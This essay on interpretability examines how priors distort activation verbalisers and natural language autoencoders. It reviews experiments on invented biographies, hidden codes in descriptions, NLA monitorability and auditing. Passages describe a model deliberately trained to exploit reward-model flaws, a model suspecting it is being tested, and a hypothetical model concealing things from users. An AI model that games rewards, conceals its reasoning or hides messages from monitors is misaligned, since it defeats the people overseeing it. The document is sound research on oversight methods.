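Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between its input and its output. They might use a stable summary of the *Maren* item to investigate how the model represents this particular accident, what it expects of ferry accidents in general, or whether any capable learner would sort accidents into the same kinds. A stable summary that depends mainly on the prior is good evidence about the model's general expectations. But it can mislead researchers about the particular accident, and it is weaker evidence about other learners than it seems.

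### General expectations as the object of study

Suppose an insurer plans to use a model to sort accident reports, and worries that the model treats groundings as harmless. The insurer runs chains from a hundred reports, and nearly all of them end with "no one was hurt", including those that began with injuries. These endpoints reflect the model's prior, which makes them useful to the insurer, who set out to study what the model tends to assume.

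The learned-prior argument is strongest when the goal is to study the prior itself. Zhu and Griffiths ran their chains with GPT-4 to do this, and chains that still depended on their starting values would have been less useful. The prior doesn't have to be accurate. If a third of all groundings injured somebody, the insurer would have even more reason to know that the model's prior favors no injuries. The chains' endpoints still need careful interpretation, because greedy decoding and preference training can both make a mild tendency look like a certainty.

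### What the model made of one input

Comparing only the item with the final summary can mislead someone who wants to know how the model represented the accident on the *Maren*. Suppose the item mentions two broken legs and the chain still ends with "no one was hurt". The model may have overlooked the injuries, or it may have represented them and lost them later, while shortening its own text. If it would have answered "two" when asked how many passengers were hurt, immediately after reading the item, then it did represent the injuries.

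If the item doesn't mention injuries, a researcher could make the opposite mistake and think the model inferred from "waded ashore" that everyone was well, when it only added a stock ending. Both mistakes are possible even when the prior is accurate.

### Counting the training text twice

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different learners form the same concepts because the world favours those concepts. Models learn from text that people wrote, so when a model's summaries describe accidents in the terms people use, the match does not show that two learners formed the same concepts independently. An interpreter who cites both the human concept and the model's concept as evidence counts the same text twice, once as a record of how people think and once through the model trained on it. Citing a second model with similar training counts it a third time.

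A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose an interpreter starts with even odds that a concept is natural. A learner that forms its own concepts would adopt this one with a probability of 80 percent if it is natural and 20 percent if it is not. If people and two models had each arrived at it independently, the odds that it is natural would be

$$4\times4\times4=64\text{ to }1.$$

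But suppose that each model adopts the human concept 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is natural, and forms its own in the remaining cases. The probability that a model shares the concept is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the concept is natural and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it is not. Each model's agreement multiplies the odds by only 0.98 / 0.92, or about 1.07, so the final odds are about 4.5 to 1, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the people.

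That evidence has some value, since people have had a long time to discard concepts that don't work, but the models add little to it. Better evidence would come from a learner that reached the concept by another route, such as a model trained only on ships' positions and water depths that still came to treat groundings as a kind of event.

### Putting activations into words

Most interpretability research studies a model's internals rather than its summaries. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each word. People can't read these lists directly, so several methods use a second language model to describe them in words. The activation then corresponds to the source and the description to the summary. The theorem about long chains doesn't apply because there is only one step, but the second model has its own prior and can use it to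 fill in information missing from the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions reveal anything about the model under study beyond what was in its input. The paper calls the model under study the target and the model that writes the description the verbaliser. In a typical test, the target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser gets the resulting activations along with a question about the country's currency. Earlier researchers counted the answer "dollar" as a success.

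The study covered two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbaliser without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, inserts the activations of all the words at one layer and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, with no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

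| Model | Text only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes' scores are not very stable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama 3 test with the computations in a different order, Patchscopes' average rose to 0.49.

LIT tied with the baseline, but it still used the activations. Its verbaliser never saw the text, so it must have got the country in the question from them. But the activations may have conveyed only the words "United States", and the verbaliser may have supplied "dollar" from its own prior. The test can't distinguish this from a case in which the target had already retrieved the currency.

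To see whether the activations carry enough of the text for that, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from them. Given all the activations from one layer, it recovered the text almost verbatim. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the recovered text, and its scores on the six kinds of fact again averaged 0.64. With a single activation, the recovered text was much less accurate but still enough to match Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

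#### When the two models know different things

An interpreter can separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's only where the two differ. Li and colleagues created such differences by inventing people and training the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted the name. In a second, they shuffled these details so that none could be guessed from the name. In a third, they made up both the names and the details. The table gives the results with Llama 3 for the question about a person's country.

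| What the target had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| The same countries, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented countries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scores 0.72, twice the baseline, when the right answer is the one the name suggests, but only 0.03 when it isn't. When the target had learned shuffled biographies, the verbaliser's answers agreed better with the original biographies than with the shuffled ones. The verbaliser was giving what would be expected of somebody with that name rather than reading what the target had learned.

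The verbaliser may have failed in some of these cases because the activations didn't contain the answer. The target had learned the biographies, but it may not have retrieved a person's country at the layers that Li and colleagues examined. Even then, an interpreter would have got a plausible country instead of a warning that the information was missing.

In a further experiment with the roles reversed, the verbaliser was trained on the invented biographies and the target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been. A verbaliser that reported only information held in the target would have scored zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of this may be guessing, but the target can't have supplied facts that it was never trained on.

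These answers matched the biographies but misdescribed the target. The same can happen with facts about the real world. A model trained on reliable text will often produce the true sentence "The currency of the United States is the dollar", but that sentence may still be wrong as a report on what another model computed at a certain layer. The learned-prior argument supports the sentence only as a statement about currencies.

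### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced a method that puts more pressure on a description to match its activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model and use them as follows:

1. The target, whose weights stay fixed, processes a text. The researchers save its activation at one word and one layer.
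2. The verbaliser receives this activation in the place where the representation of a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that made a close reconstruction possible.

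If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of $\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. To judge the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with that of a system that ignores the description and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{variance explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

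A score of 0 means the descriptions were no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Training can't start from unmodified copies of the model, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude the text but not the activation, and asked it to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. So the verbaliser has already learned Claude's account of what happens inside language models before it gets any reward for reconstruction.

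### How much reconstruction proves

Training on reconstruction partly addresses the worry about priors. If the verbaliser wrote the same general description from its prior for every ferry grounding, the reconstructor would produce the same activation each time and miss whatever was distinctive about the *Maren*, which would count as error. The training therefore rewards dependence on the source, an incentive missing from an ordinary chain of summaries.

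But the reward is for the description as a whole, and it doesn't require the description to be true. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "tram" for ferries and "pavement" for sandbanks. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn this code and recover the activations perfectly from "a tram ran onto the pavement". To look for hidden codes, Anthropic's researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor probably relies mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. But these tests would not expose the tram code, because a French translation would still refer to a tram instead of a ferry.

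Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the general objection that a description may contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does in the model. For example, "the man in the green coat" can be enough to find someone in a crowd even if his coat is blue, as long as nobody else's coat is close to green.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this gap on one publicly released NLA. The NLA's own reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose result was closest to the real activation won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2 percent of comparisons against versions of itself with one claim changed to something false, where guessing would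 give 50 percent. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this second result might be no better than chance. A description as a whole can therefore depend on its source even when a particular claim in it does not. For example, a summary might keep the name *Maren* from its source but add "no one was hurt" whatever the source contains.

Some true statements also earn no reward. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Four activations are equally likely and can be drawn as arrows of length 1 pointing north, east, south and west. Without a description, a reconstructor that answers "east" has squared errors of 2, 0, 2 and 4 in the four cases, or 2 on average. If the description truthfully rules out north and south, the same answer has errors of 0 and 4 in the remaining cases. The average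 is still 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for halving the number of possibilities. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that rewards such information.

### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text that the target was processing. Claims about the text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details. The description of a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. The passage did not cite that source, but it is a reasonable guess for a text of that kind.

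Reconstruction gives such guesses some support. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims that fitted the theme hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. The title of a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history, whether or not the title was in the text. The differences were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

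The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text either contradicted or did not support more than 75 percent of the claims. That figure includes claims the text didn't address, so it doesn't measure how many were false. In one example, the text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

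The descriptions became more informative at the same time. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked another model who lent the book, giving it a description of either the right text or the other one, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer. At the start of training, the correct answer was typically two or three times as probable with the right description as with the other. After a few hundred updates, it was about three to eleven times as probable. NLA descriptions therefore include facts that a general expectation could not supply, but they also include invented ones, written just as fluently.

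According to Lek and colleagues, a later study found that NLAs with different starting descriptions reached similar reconstruction accuracy, even though their claims differed in plausibility. In NLAs with the normal start, the claims became less plausible during training. A good reconstruction score therefore can't show that the claims are true, and what a verbaliser writes depends partly on the writer of its starting descriptions.

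### A verbaliser that is a copy of the target

An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so if it fills a gap from its own knowledge, that knowledge is largely the target's too. This complicates the lesson from the experiments with invented biographies. For general expectations, there is a good argument that the source of the answer doesn't matter.

Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoder (NLA) method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those flaws. One of its habits was putting chocolate in recipes. Automated investigators had to find the cause of such habits without access to the documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)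 reports that they succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one.

The NLA's own training text didn't contain the documents either, yet its descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, because the verbaliser was a copy of a model that had learned about it in training. This isn't a problem for an investigator who wants to know what the model has learned, but it is for one who wants to know whether the model was using the study when it wrote a particular recipe, since the verbaliser might have added the mention itself.

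An NLA for a later layer of the same model mentioned individual habits but not reward models, which suggests that the activations did contribute. Its verbaliser had presumably learned about the study too, so if the explanations came only from what the verbalisers had learned, they should have mentioned reward models at both layers.

### A description that was right about the model and wrong about the user

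The best evidence that NLAs can reveal more than true facts and the input text is a case where the model was mistaken. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. When the researchers changed the vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian.

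Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found it. Somebody had translated prompts into English but left the matching answers in the original language, so the model had learned to look for signs that an English message was "really" a foreign one. A verbaliser that only recovered the text probably wouldn't have mentioned Russian so early, and neither would one that relied on sensible expectations about people who write in English. The description had little support as a claim about the user, but it was right about the model.

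This also shows how much an interpreter loses by preferring whatever is true of the world. An interpreter who discarded every description that didn't fit the conversation would have missed the clue to the faulty data.

### Why errors gather on unusual inputs

A verbaliser that falls back on its general expectation will usually be right on an ordinary input. Suppose one grounding in five injures somebody, and a verbaliser reads the activation correctly half the time and otherwise writes that nobody was hurt. Out of a hundred groundings, it describes 90 correctly, but all ten errors fall among the twenty with injuries, so it gets only half of those right.

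The problem grows as the case of interest becomes rarer. If a model conceals something from its users in one conversation out of a thousand, a verbaliser that does not use the activation and always reports honest behaviour will be right 99.9 percent of the time but useless to an auditor. An average score over typical inputs mostly measures how typical those inputs are, which is also why the score fell from 0.72 to 0.03 in the experiment with shuffled biographies.

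General expectations can also produce false alarms. In a check of fifty real coding sessions, descriptions from Anthropic's NLA seemed to show that the model suspected it was being tested in two of them. Both were conversations about designing tests. The descriptions identified that theme correctly, but the grading procedure misclassified it as suspicion.

Anthropic points out that readers can easily check invented details about a conversation against the text, but that similar errors about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Training can reduce the errors that people can check. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions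 became vague. It is uncertain how far the gain in accuracy extends to claims about the model itself, because the judge had no facts to check those claims against.

### Controls for methods that describe activations

An obvious control is to test how well a model can answer from the input text alone. If it answers just as accurately, the test gives no reason to think that the description revealed anything about the target. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, give this problem as one reason why it is hard to evaluate activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. The earlier *Activation Oracles* (2025) tried to avoid it with questions whose answers were not in the input, such as questions about facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning.

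NLAs have passed one test of this sort. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. The descriptions apparently contained information that Qwen had registered but couldn't report. But the result depends on which model reads the texts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the texts alone, so a more capable model could find the information there.

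The results are less encouraging for questions about why a model did something. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen answered thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the NLA description had to show whether the mark had misled it. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method helped much. They cite an earlier finding that several methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

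A second control is to alter the input, as with summaries, and compare the results for an unusual version of the text with those for the original. Anthropic used it to check descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected a test. The researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Signs of suspicion became less frequent or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Šekrst and Geld object that this doesn't establish a belief. An activation that responded only to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same direction. The experiment supports the claim that the descriptions depend on something in the input, but the word "suspicion" might still come from the verbaliser. To test that, the researchers would have to vary the wording separately from the likelihood of a test.

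An experiment can also keep the text fixed and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used versions of a model that had each learned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbaliser came from the original model and had not trained on any of these versions. When three versions read the same text, it gave a different answer for each. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the difference, so it must have come from the activations.

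That experiment already includes the remaining control, a verbaliser whose knowledge differs from the target's. The verbaliser should lack some facts that the target has, to test whether the method can recover them from the target, and have some that the target lacks, to test whether the method wrongly attributes them to the target. Li and colleagues found failures of both kinds with LIT and Patchscopes. They did not test NLAs, so it is unclear how an NLA would perform if its verbaliser were trained on biographies that the target had not seen.

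Even a description that passes these tests shows only what an activation contains, and the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activation and observing how the model's behavior changes. Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

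Anthropic did something similar with an NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and ended about half of its lines with "mouse" or "house". A weakness of this test is that an activation made from a text about mice might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number while its instructions promised a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even one. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference, it gave odd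 numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention any number to write.
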